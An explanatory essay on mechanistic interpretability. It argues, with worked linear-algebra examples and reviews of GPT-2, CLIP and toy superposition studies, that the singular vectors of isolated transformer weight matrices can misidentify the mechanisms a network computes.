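# Why singular vectors of isolated weight matrices can mislead about mechanisms

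## What the SVD says about a matrix, and what a mechanism is

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ranked by size, each pairing one input direction with one output direction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithms that trained neural networks run. They apply the SVD to a network's weight matrices and often treat the top few pairs of directions as parts of the algorithm. The method needs no data or further training, and on language models it often returns directions that people can name. But those directions may not match what the network computes, because the SVD of a matrix depends only on that matrix, while the network's computation also depends on its inputs and all its other matrices.

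### The matrices inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a sum. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its own output back. The stream's coordinate axes have no special status, because one could rotate the stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the network's behavior. Single coordinates are therefore poor candidates for interpretation, and a good part of the SVD's appeal is that it gives researchers another way to pick out directions.

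Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream. Two matrices describe what a head does. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines which tokens the head attends to. If x is the vector of the attending token and y the vector of a token it might attend to, the score is xᵀW_QᵀW_K y, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head copies. For each attended token, the head adds W_O W_V y, multiplied by the attention weight, to the residual stream of the attending token. Both matrices are as wide as the residual stream, which has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions. But both pass through the head's own smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so their rank can't exceed the dimension of that space.

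The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It computes W_out f(W_in x), where f is a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately. Because f comes between the two matrices, they can't be multiplied into one. Transformers also normalize the stream's vector before a layer reads it, a step that Elhage and colleagues omit to simplify the algebra.

### The decomposition and its guarantee

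Let W take a column vector x to y = Wx. Its SVD is

W = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where the right singular vectors vᵢ are orthonormal (of length one and perpendicular to each other), the left singular vectors uᵢ are orthonormal too, and the singular values σᵢ are nonnegative and run from largest to smallest. Applied to an input, this gives Wx = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ·x) uᵢ. The matrix reads the component of x along vᵢ, stretches it by σᵢ and writes the result along uᵢ. The number of nonzero terms is the rank of W. For a QK matrix both sides read: the score is Σ σᵢ (uᵢ·x)(vᵢ·y), so uᵢ picks out a direction in the attending token and vᵢ a direction in the token it attends to.

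Take the 2×2 matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). They are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues 45 and 5, and the singular values are the square roots of these, about 6.71 and 2.24. Multiplying each vᵢ by W and dividing by σᵢ gives u₁ = (1, 3)/√10 and u₂ = (3, −1)/√10. Written out as matrices, the two terms are

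[3, 0; 4, 5] = [1.5, 1.5; 4.5, 4.5] + [1.5, −1.5; −0.5, 0.5]

with a semicolon between rows.

Every matrix equals such a sum exactly. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank k is closer to W than the sum of the first k terms. This holds for both the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) and the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector). In the example, the first term accounts for 45 of the 50 units of squared Frobenius norm, or 90%, which is the most any rank-one matrix can achieve.

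That 90%, however, depends only on the matrix and weights all input directions equally. The squared Frobenius error equals the average squared output error only if the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Suppose instead that the inputs W receives in this network all lie near (1, −1). On that input, W returns (3, −1), while the best rank-one approximation returns zero, so the output comes entirely from the "small" term. For inputs with mean zero and covariance C, the error to minimize is the Frobenius norm of (W − W_k)C^½, and truncating the plain SVD does not in general minimize it.

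### What the SVD leaves open

The SVD doesn't fix the signs of singular vectors. Since (−uᵢ)(−vᵢ)ᵀ = uᵢvᵢᵀ, flipping both vectors of a pair gives an equally valid SVD, and the software determines which version a researcher sees. The choice of sign matters because networks are not linear throughout. A ReLU, the nonlinearity that passes positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, treats v and −v differently. A property such as "this text is in French" also has no natural negative, since it is either present or absent.

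Equal singular values are a bigger problem. If σ₁ = σ₂ = σ, put the two left vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U and the two right vectors as the columns of V. Their joint contribution to W is σUVᵀ. For any 2×2 rotation R, RRᵀ is the identity, so one may insert it in the middle:

σUVᵀ = σU(RRᵀ)Vᵀ = σ(UR)(VR)ᵀ

The columns of UR and VR are also orthonormal, and they form an equally valid SVD. For example, the matrix with rows (3, −4) and (4, 3) is a rotation times 5, so any pair of perpendicular unit vectors in the plane can serve as its right singular vectors. Of these vectors, the matrix determines only the plane they span.

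Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. *Singular vectors under random perturbation* (Vu, 2010) gives a small example. The diagonal matrix with entries 1 + ε and 1 − ε has singular vectors along the axes. Raising or lowering each entry by ε can produce the matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The singular values stay the same, but however small ε is, the singular vectors turn by 45 degrees, so each becomes an equal mixture of the original two. When ε = 0.001, the entries change only in the third decimal place, which could happen through rounding or a few more steps of training.

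A classical theorem of Wedin rules this out when the change E to the matrix is small compared with the gap between the top two singular values. The sine of the angle by which the top singular vector turns is at most a constant times ‖E‖/(σ₁ − σ₂), where ‖E‖ is the spectral norm of E. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a general version that bounds the movement of the whole subspace spanned by the first r singular vectors, and the only gap it depends on is σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁. So if the top r singular values are close together but well above the rest, their singular vectors span a stable subspace, even though the individual vectors are close to arbitrary. These are worst-case bounds. Vu proves that random noise turns the singular vectors less when an n×n matrix has low rank r: if the top singular value is large enough, a gap of order √(r log n) suffices where the classical bound requires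 √n. Attention heads have low-rank matrices, but it is not obvious that the changes of interest there behave like random noise.

A matrix's SVD can also change when the network's behavior does not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that applying any invertible linear map to a set of word embeddings, and its inverse to the weights that read them, gives an identical model. In the example above, doubling the first coordinate upstream and halving the first column of W leaves every output the same, but the singular values become about 5.42 and 1.38, and the singular vectors turn as well. This happens because the SVD relies on lengths and right angles in the space of activations, and the network's behavior need not single out one way of measuring them.

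### Features, superposition and mechanisms

Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. When several features are active, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. It is harder to say which properties count as features. Elhage and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively prefer the third. They also note that "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" look like mixtures of features.

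The 2×2 example produces those mixtures. Let the first input coordinate signal "cat" and the second "car". Then W outputs (3, 4) for a cat and (0, 5) for a car. Splitting W by columns gives two rank-one maps, one per feature, which sum to W just as exactly as the SVD's terms do. The SVD's input directions are instead cat + car and cat − car, because its output directions must be perpendicular and the two columns are not (their cosine is 0.8). If the car column had been (−8, 6), which is perpendicular to (3, 4) and twice as long, the right singular vectors would have been "car" and "cat". In that case, spectral reading, which means inferring what a matrix does in the network from its singular vectors and singular values alone, would have worked.

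Superposition makes the mismatch unavoidable. A network has features in superposition when it represents more of them than it has dimensions, using directions that are not orthogonal. The SVD returns at most as many directions as the matrix has rank, so it cannot give every feature its own direction. Because the features' directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a single decoder of a given type can recover each feature to a given accuracy. Whether this is possible depends heavily on the type of decoder. With two features in a single dimension, any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly if they are rarely active.

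A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that causes its output on some inputs and can be removed without affecting its output on others. Calling something a mechanism is a stronger claim than calling it a feature. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale from the feature merely being present in the activations to it explaining the computation, and they note that a network might not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

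Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but they contend that a single direction in the space of all the network's weights implements it. When an input calls on the fact, changing the weights along that direction changes the output. On other inputs one can ablate it, here by setting the weights along that direction to zero, and nothing happens. They propose three criteria for a decomposition into mechanisms:

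- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights.
- Minimality: as few components as possible are at work on any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as few matrices, and as few ranks within them, as possible.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the same three. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds a stricter test, that removing unneeded components in any combination, wholly or in part, must leave the output intact.

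The SVD of a weight matrix is faithful to that matrix by construction, and each of its terms is simple in that it has rank one. The SVD is not optimized for minimality, because its calculation uses no inputs. When the example matrix receives the input (1, 0), which represents a cat and no car, the first SVD term contributes (1.5, 4.5) and the second contributes (1.5, −0.5). Both are needed to produce the correct output, (3, 4). If the matrix is split by columns instead, deleting the car term leaves the output unchanged. Under the ablation test, then, the columns qualify as mechanisms on such inputs, unlike the SVD terms.

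It is an open question how far this applies to large networks. The definition assumes that a network has separable parts that it does not use all the time, and Bushnaq and colleagues concede in a footnote that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

### From "stretched most" to "part of the algorithm"

A large singular value means that the matrix stretches a certain input direction more than others. In current practice, researchers infer from this that the direction is part of the network's algorithm. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the vision-language model CLIP, takes the SVD of each head's OV matrix to find the "most significant features" that the head can extract and write back to the residual stream. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) list several earlier studies of attention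 heads that relied on a match between singular vectors and features, and find that none had examined in detail why or when the match occurs.

For the inference to go through, all of the following have to hold, at least roughly:

- **Number:** the matrix takes part in no more mechanisms than its rank.
- **Right angles:** the mechanisms read from perpendicular directions and write to perpendicular directions.
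- **Gaps:** the singular values are far enough apart to pin down individual vectors, and not only the subspaces they span.
- **Inputs:** real activations vary about equally in all directions, so that the stretch reflects how much the matrix actually writes.
- **Coordinates:** ordinary length and angle in activation space mean something to the rest of the network.
- **Downstream effect:** later layers respond to an output in proportion to its length, whatever its direction or sign.
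- **Boundaries:** each mechanism fits inside the one matrix under study, and does not depend on combining it with other heads or layers.

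## GPT-2's singular vectors read as lists of words

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, at the AI company Conjecture, took the SVD of weight matrices in OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and translated the singular vectors into words. For most of the leading vectors in the later layers, the words shared a recognizable topic, such as newspapers, frost or politics. They published the work as *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices Are Highly Interpretable*, and several later studies of singular vectors start from it.

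### From a vector to a word list

A transformer's last step multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The resulting scores, called logits, set the probability of each token coming next. Every layer adds to the same stream, so multiplying W_U by a vector from anywhere in the network shows which tokens that vector would favor. Researchers had already done this with activations and the weights of single neurons. Millidge and Black found that most neurons gave incoherent lists of tokens, and tried singular vectors instead.

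They took the SVD of a head's OV matrix or of one of the two MLP matrices, W_in and W_out, and kept the singular vectors that lie in the residual stream. These were the left vectors of OV and W_out, which write to the stream, and the right vectors of W_in, which read from it. They then multiplied each vector by W_U and read off the tokens with the highest scores.

*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest argument for reading weights this way. Any vector in the stream can be converted into scores over the vocabulary and back again with an inverse map, so every dot product inside the model equals an interaction between vocabulary items. The algebra is exact, but the word lists depend on approximations. An exact inverse works badly when people read only the top few tokens, so Dar and colleagues use the transpose of the embedding matrix instead.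 They also leave out biases and normalization, on the grounds that normalization changes a vector's size but not its direction.

Omitting the scale and bias of GPT-2's final normalization changes which tokens rank highest. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, ranked the vocabulary by the length of each token's embedding, and "SPONSORED" came first, while "for" and "in" came near the bottom. When Molina included the scale and bias, the top tokens were "the", the comma and "and".

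### What the lists contained

Most of the examples come from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. In head 10 of layer 22, the words for the second singular vector were about writing, those for the third and fourth about recordings, those for the fifth and sixth about journals, newspapers and reading, and those for the seventh about social media. Many heads had an overall theme like this, with each vector covering one aspect of it. Head 3 of the same layer had no such theme, and its vectors covered subjects including frost, rain, dogs and the undead. The two ends of a vector often gave separate readable lists, sometimes with contrasting meanings such as fire and ice.

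Vectors from the MLP matrices covered a wider mix of topics than those from attention heads and stayed readable further down the ranking. The attention heads' lists often began to degrade at around the 30th vector, whereas many of the MLP lists still made sense after the 50th, though most did not by about the 100th.

Millidge and Black judged 70–80% of the top 50 vectors in the later layers highly interpretable. For a fuller count, they labelled 40 vectors of W_in in each layer by hand, 960 in total, which took about six hours, or about 20 seconds per vector. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted one meaning, and rejected doubtful cases and lists that clearly mixed topics.

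Millidge and Black then had GPT-3 label the top 30 vectors of the MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They prompted it first to name a common theme and then to judge whether that theme was correct, and they counted a vector as interpretable only if it passed both steps. The share of interpretable vectors rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones, with a similar pattern in all three sizes. They had no correct answers to check the labels against, though. They found their own labels debatable, and GPT-3 tended to invent meanings for lists that had none.

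Even a coherent list describes only part of its vector. When Millidge and Black turned a vector's top tokens back into a direction, that direction had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original vector, so it accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length. They did not know why the cosine was so low.

### What did not fit

The first singular vector, the direction the matrix stretches most, was usually among the least informative, which suggests that stretch doesn't measure importance. Its two ends almost always listed the most frequent and the least frequent tokens. Brown, commenting on the post, reported something similar in the image classifier VGG-16, where the top direction tended to encode a fur or hair texture common to many classes.

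These vectors may still be important. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, Molina passed common nouns through each head separately and found that the heads with the largest outputs promoted tokens like "the" and "and". Most heads individually promoted seemingly arbitrary words, but the sum of the heads' outputs preserved the noun's meaning. Molina suggests that the heads jointly offset a bias toward common tokens. If so, any one head's word lists are a poor guide to what the layer does.

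Early layers were also hard to read. In GPT-2 medium, most vectors were uninterpretable at about layer 5 and earlier. The exceptions often concerned grammar or spelling, such as adverbs ending in "-ly" or fragments of words. Molina repeated the exercise on three layers of GPT-2 small and looked at both the reading and the writing side of each OV matrix. Of the 12 heads in each layer, none were interpretable in layer 0, one in layer 5, and nine in layer 11, the last layer. One of these nine dealt with jobs and industries, mapping "Dairy" to "USDA" and "trading" to "Sales".

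Millidge and Black had little success with QK matrices at any depth. They suspect that attention often depends on a token's position or grammatical role, which a list of words can't express. An induction head, for example, attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whatever that token is. Molina found that some vector pairs in layer 0 made sense, such as one linking "self, class, import" to "Python". In the last layer, the attending side of the QK matrices showed the same themes as the OV matrices, but the attended side showed no clear pattern.

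The hand labels and the automatic labels also disagreed. In the hand labels, interpretability was low for the first vector, highest for the middle ones and lower again further down. In GPT-3's labels, it stayed at 70–80% across all 30 ranks. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency. The prompt may explain part of it, because one of its worked examples listed very common words and punctuation marks and gave the answer that most of them were prepositions. GPT-3 could then have judged interpretable the same frequency vectors that the human labellers rejected.

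### What a word list leaves out

Suppose a head attends to a token whose vector is y, with attention weight a. The i-th term of the SVD then adds a σᵢ(vᵢ·y)uᵢ to the stream. If no later layer did anything with this, the logit of a token t would change by

a σᵢ (vᵢ·y)(w_t·uᵢ)

where w_t is the row of W_U for t, and leaving aside a rescaling by the final normalization. The word list for uᵢ ranks tokens by the last factor alone. The singular value also comes from the weights, but a and vᵢ·y depend on the text. If vᵢ·y is near zero, the direction has no effect, however clear its list. If it is negative, the head writes −uᵢ and promotes the tokens at the other end.

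Finding out when a direction is active therefore requires data, or at least examining the singular vectors on the matrix's input side. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) labels singular vectors by the text that activates them. It takes the top three vectors of each head's query, key, value and output matrices and treats the two signs as separate features, which gives 12,288 features for a model with 512 heads. It then scans five million tokens and generates an explanation of each feature from the 16 passages that activate it most. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (Xue and Andrzejak, 2026) treats GPT-2's MLPs as pairs of a "detector" that responds to a pattern in the input and an "effector" that carries the output's meaning, and measures how much each contributes directly to a prediction.

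Later layers can also change the effect of a direction. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) tested how much this happens in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. They added a write direction u to the residual stream, recorded the change in the logits at the last token, and compared it with the scores from multiplying u by the unembedding. Their directions came from SVDs of blocks of columns rather than whole matrices, and they averaged over at most eight texts.

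For the MLPs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was between −0.03 and 0.07 in the first six layers, 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.91 in the last layer. For attention, it was 0.00 to 0.53 in the first six layers, still only 0.33 to 0.49 in layers 18 to 24, and 0.75 in the last. So word lists were of almost no use for predicting how a direction in Gemma's early MLPs affects the output. The unreadable early layers of GPT-2 may have the same explanation. Their vectors could belong to real mechanisms that write to later layers in directions the unembedding does not turn into readable words.

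### Removing the "fire" vector

Millidge and Black also tested whether a vector's list of words matched its effect. They deleted the vector associated with fire from the OV matrix of head 3 in layer 22 by subtracting its term σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, which needs no training. On a prompt that strongly cued the word "fire", the log-probability of "fire" fell substantially more than when they deleted other vectors of the same head. Deleting the vector associated with ice raised that log-probability.

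This shows that the fire direction was active on that prompt and that its effect reached the output. The specificity of the effect is less surprising, because the "fire" vector is the one among the head's vectors with a large w_t·uᵢ for t = "fire". By the formula above, removing it should affect that logit most, provided the head's input has a component along vᵢ. Removing a mixture of several singular vectors that also pointed toward "fire" could have had a similar effect. Layer 22 is also close to the output, where word lists are most likely to predict effects correctly.

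Removing one singular vector rarely changed the model's overall behavior. Millidge and Black think this is because many layers do similar processing. This redundancy makes it hard to call the vector a mechanism in its own right. It contributed to one output on one prompt, but the behavior mostly persisted without it. They don't measure how removing it affects the model on ordinary text.

One commenter proposed a stronger test: find all the output directions in the network that correspond to "fire", remove their direct effect on the output, and see whether accuracy collapses on sentences where the next word is "fire". Another asked what removing all the uninterpretable vectors, or all the interpretable ones, would do. The researchers liked the first idea. They had not tried the second and suspected it would damage the network too much to be informative.

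### Whether the SVD's axes are special

As a control, Millidge and Black applied their method to random Gaussian matrices and found no meaningful lists, so training must have left structure in the weights. *Small Singular Values Matter* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing trained transformers with the predictions of random matrix theory. Both the largest and the smallest singular values depart from those predictions, so a ranking by singular value would put some of this structure at the bottom. The singular vectors at both ends overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the activations.

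But a random matrix differs from a trained one in every respect, so the control can't show which aspect of the trained matrix makes the lists readable. It could be the individual singular vectors, or only the subspace they span. To separate these, one could keep the subspace and rotate the axes. Let the columns of U be the top k write directions, let V hold the matching read directions and Σ the singular values, and let R be any k×k rotation. Then

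UΣVᵀ = (UR)(RᵀΣVᵀ)

so the rotated write directions, with suitably adjusted read directions, give exactly the same part of the matrix. If the columns of UR produced equally coherent word lists, coherence would be no evidence for the SVD's own axes.

The result might well differ between heads. In head 10 of layer 22, a mixture of "journals" and "recordings" would still look like a direction about media. Head 3 would be a harder test, because mixing a direction about dogs with one about frost should produce a visibly incoherent list.

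No one seems to have published results of this test on OV or MLP matrices. Manvi and Tajreen compare whole-matrix singular vectors with random directions, single columns and their own column blocks. Their score is the average share of a layer's output energy (squared length) along each direction. Rotating a set of perpendicular directions within their span doesn't change this average, so it can't single out the SVD's axes.

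Readable word lists can arise from word co-occurrence alone. One commenter pointed out that latent semantic analysis, an older method that takes the SVD of a table of how often each word occurs in each document, also produces readable topics, at least after a "varimax" rotation of the axes. The most readable axes therefore need not be the SVD's. In the same discussion, one author conceded that GPT-2 might use directions that combine several singular vectors, and that their method could not rule this out.

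Another commenter objected that the vectors might not be stable. In the original plot for one OV matrix, nearly all the singular values seemed to be either about 10 or about 0, and close values leave the individual vectors poorly determined. One author replied that the plot was misleading because the matrix has rank 64, and the drop to zero after the 64th value had compressed the first 64 on the logarithmic scale. The replotted spectrum fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6, and no value was very close to its neighbor.

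This reply addresses near-ties, but the lower-ranked vectors may still be unstable. If the singular values fall from about 10 to 0.6 by a constant percentage, each is about 4% smaller than the one before. The gap between neighboring values is then about 0.4 at the top and 0.03 at the bottom, and Wedin's bound depends on the absolute gap. A small change to the weights could therefore mix the later vectors while barely turning the first ones. Adding slight noise to the matrix and reading the lists again would show whether this matters in practice.

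Another method avoids choosing axes. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects each token's unembedding vector onto the whole subspace that a head reads from or writes to, and lists the tokens with the longest projections. Rotating the axes does not change these lengths. The list describes the head as a whole and does not divide it into parts.

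### The same approach in CLIP

*From Weights to Concepts* extends the approach to CLIP, which maps images and captions into a shared space. It analyzes the write directions of every attention head in the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, 4,096 vectors in all. The encoder has no unembedding, so the study uses the model's final projection to map each vector into the shared space, then approximates it as a positive combination of a few phrases from a pool of 1.35 million. An algorithm picks the phrases one at a time, favoring those that match the unexplained part of the vector and resemble the phrases already chosen. For the first vector of head 8 in layer 23, the phrases include "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds".

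To check these labels, the study had a language model rate the phrase sets for coherence, but the algorithm rewards coherence directly, so high ratings are partly a product of the method. Replacing the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions from phrases barely reduced image classification accuracy. The images most similar to a vector also tended to match its label, as judged by a second model.

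The most informative check uses Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds do not match the birds' natural habitats. The researchers used a language model to pick out the vectors whose labels concerned backgrounds or locations, then set those vectors' singular values to zero. They compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen singular vectors, and with removing whole heads chosen by an earlier method that labels heads from their activations.

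| Edit to CLIP | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular vectors removed | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads removed | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Singular vectors with background labels removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This is better evidence than the fire experiment, because the labels predicted an effect on a whole dataset. But it supports the labels more than the axes, because removing whole heads achieves about nine tenths of the improvement, and the random control removes other singular vectors instead of rotated ones. In a head that deals entirely with locations, every choice of axes would lead to the same edit. Rescaling singular values by their relevance to a task had a smaller effect, raising accuracy on three classification datasets by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points.

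The labels fit less well in earlier layers, as in GPT-2, and slightly less well on the reading side of the heads. The study suggests that both happen because the final projection best suits vectors near the output.

The study finds heads that specialize in color in three sizes of CLIP, but their leading singular vectors differ. In ViT-L/14, the first pair reads yellowish colors and writes red, while in the smaller ViT-B/32 it reads shades of white and writes black. Each model may learn a subspace for color that the SVD happens to divide differently, or the models may actually use different axes.

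## A small network with more features than dimensions

No one has a list of GPT-2's true features to check its singular vectors against. Elhage and colleagues chose the features for the toy model they trained in 2022, so its singular vectors can be checked. Each coordinate of the input x is one feature, which is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the features into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and is trained to reconstruct x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of W, wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i.

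How W arranges the features depends on how often they are active. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs keeps the two most important features, at right angles, and drops the other three. If the features are equally important and each is active on 5% of inputs, the network keeps all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

The pentagon works because the features rarely interfere with each other. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, Wᵀh is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU removes the negative values, and a negative bias reduces the small positive ones. Several active features at once cause larger errors, but this happens on about 2% of inputs when each feature is active 5% of the time, compared with 81% when each is active half the time. Shi and colleagues calculate the threshold for two on-or-off features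 sharing one dimension. If each is on with probability p, dropping one gives an average squared error of p, while storing both in opposite directions gives 2p², so sharing is better whenever p is below one half.

### Five features in a plane

Place the five unit vectors at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Then W is the 2×5 matrix

[1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31; 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59, −0.95]

The squares in each row sum to 2.5, and the two rows are perpendicular. So WWᵀ = 2.5·I, and both singular values are √2.5, or about 1.58. (Trained pentagons lie slightly off the unit circle, because the network adjusts the vectors' length to compensate for the bias. This rescales both singular values equally.)

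The left singular vectors of W are eigenvectors of WWᵀ. Here WWᵀ = 2.5·I, so every nonzero vector in the plane is an eigenvector, and any two perpendicular directions can serve as the left singular vectors. The network's behavior doesn't single out a pair either, because it depends on W only through WᵀW, which stays the same if the whole pentagon is rotated.

On the input side, each right singular vector is Wᵀu/1.58 for the chosen u. Taking the two coordinate axes gives

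v₁ = (0.63, 0.20, −0.51, −0.51, 0.20)

v₂ = (0, 0.60, 0.37, −0.37, −0.60)

Both vectors are mixtures of features, and would be for any choice of u. The entry for feature i is (wᵢ·u)/1.58, which is at most 0.63, so no feature can account for more than 40% of a vector's squared length. Ablating the v₁ term removes feature 1 entirely, but it also removes about 65% of the squared length of features 3 and 4, and about 10% of that of features 2 and 5.

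Braun and colleagues propose that the columns of W are this model's true mechanisms. As in the "cat" and "car" example, removing the column of an inactive feature barely changes the output. The SVD of W has only two terms, so it could not return these five mechanisms even if the singular values were different.

The singular values are equal because the pentagon minimizes the total interference between features. For n unit vectors, the squared singular values sum to n, and the squared overlaps between different vectors, counting each pair twice, sum to Σσᵢ⁴ − n. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves that this second sum is smallest when all the singular values are equal. The pentagon reaches the minimum for its size, 7.5. Minimizing total interference therefore also leaves the SVD unable to distinguish any direction from any other.

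### Two features 60 degrees apart

The SVD can also fail when there are no more features than dimensions. Take two unit vectors w₁ and w₂ at an angle of 60°, and a matrix that reads each feature and writes it back along the same direction:

M = w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ

Since w₁·w₂ = 0.5, multiplying M by w₁ + w₂ gives 1.5(w₁ + w₂), and multiplying it by w₁ − w₂ gives 0.5(w₁ − w₂). The singular values are therefore 1.5 and 0.5. The top singular vector lies halfway between the features, 30° from each, and the second is perpendicular to it. Neither is a feature, because singular vectors must be perpendicular to each other and the features are 60° apart.

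The singular values here are well separated, so by Wedin's bound, adding a little noise to M barely changes the singular vectors. A stability test would therefore confirm that M determines these directions, even though they don't match the network's features.

If the two features are equally strong, the top singular vector stays halfway between them even as the angle between them approaches 90°, and at exactly 90° the singular values tie. A difference in strength moves the top singular vector toward the stronger feature. The table gives the results when w₁w₁ᵀ has a coefficient of 1 or 3 and w₂w₂ᵀ has a coefficient of 1.

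| Angle between features | Strengths | Singular values | Top vector's angle to w₁ | Second vector's angle to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 and 1 | 1.50, 0.50 | 30° | 60° |
| 85° | 1 and 1 | 1.09, 0.91 | 42.5° | 47.5° |
| 60° | 3 and 1 | 3.32, 0.68 | 10° | 40° |
| 85° | 3 and 1 | 3.01, 0.99 | 2.5° | 7.5° |

Spectral reading would give roughly the right answer for both features only in the last row, which requires few features, nearly perpendicular directions and clearly unequal strengths. The strengths in the toy model usually aren't clearly unequal, because the features it represents mostly have vectors of length about 1. Even on dense inputs, where the model represents two perpendicular features, the singular values are nearly equal, so the SVD finds the plane of those two features but not the features themselves.

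A mixed singular vector can be more informative than it looks. The toy model often stores two features in opposite directions along a single dimension. With W = (1, −1), the right singular vector is (1, −1)/√2, and reading its two ends separately recovers both features. Some of GPT-2's singular vectors, such as those with fire at one end and ice at the other, would fit this pattern. But if a network has many such pairs of equal strength, their singular values tie and the SVD may mix the pairs.

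In the other situation, features a and b are correlated, meaning they tend to be active together. When the network has room for only one direction, Elhage and colleagues find that it stores the halfway direction, (a + b)/√2, and ignores (a − b)/√2. Whether a halfway vector is a mistake or correct depends on which inputs occur together, and the matrix does not contain that information.

### Why the matrix does not reveal the number of features

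Suppose a matrix reads each of the pentagon's five features and writes it back along its own direction. The matrix is the sum of the five terms wᵢwᵢᵀ, which equals 2.5·I. Two perpendicular features of strength 2.5 each, three features 120° apart with strength 5/3 each, and the same pentagon rotated by any angle would all produce this matrix, so its entries cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

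The toy model's W avoids this problem only because each input coordinate is a feature, so each column gives the direction of one feature. A matrix inside a transformer receives vectors in which the features are already mixed.

Data can separate the cases because, if the features are sparse, most activations in the plane lie near five rays in the first case and near two or three in the others. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat finding features as a sparse coding problem, in which one collects activations from many inputs and writes each as a combination of a few directions from a list longer than the number of dimensions. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns such a list. Requiring that few directions be active at once narrows the otherwise unlimited choice of decompositions. Braun and colleagues narrow it with their minimality criterion instead,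 and their method recovers the toy model's columns.

An additional objective doesn't guarantee that a method will find the true features. Shi and colleagues point out that a list of directions can reconstruct the activations accurately without containing those features. In one mathematical analysis they review, the best possible sparse autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse.

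### How much superposition real networks have

The toy model proves that superposition can happen. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) likewise concludes that it occurs "in at least some situations". Researchers disagree about how much superposition language models contain.

The case for more features than dimensions is easiest to make at the output. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of at most 1,600 dimensions, so if every token counts as a feature, the features must overlap. A theory based on strong superposition predicts that a model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its width, which is an exponent of 1. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 for open language models, but they note that the study treated tokens as the features and examined only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers.

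For those layers the evidence is less direct. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". One common argument for it is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. But neurons can also do this when features are perpendicular and don't line up with them, or when a network has more dimensions than features. Another argument is that sparse autoencoders find far more interpretable features than there are dimensions, but Barez and colleagues reply that such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, ask whether the model uses those features in its computation.

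*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a way to measure superposition directly. It estimates an effective number of features from the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations, and counts a layer as being in superposition if that number exceeds the layer's dimension. The estimate depends on the quality of the autoencoder, so it does not settle the dispute.

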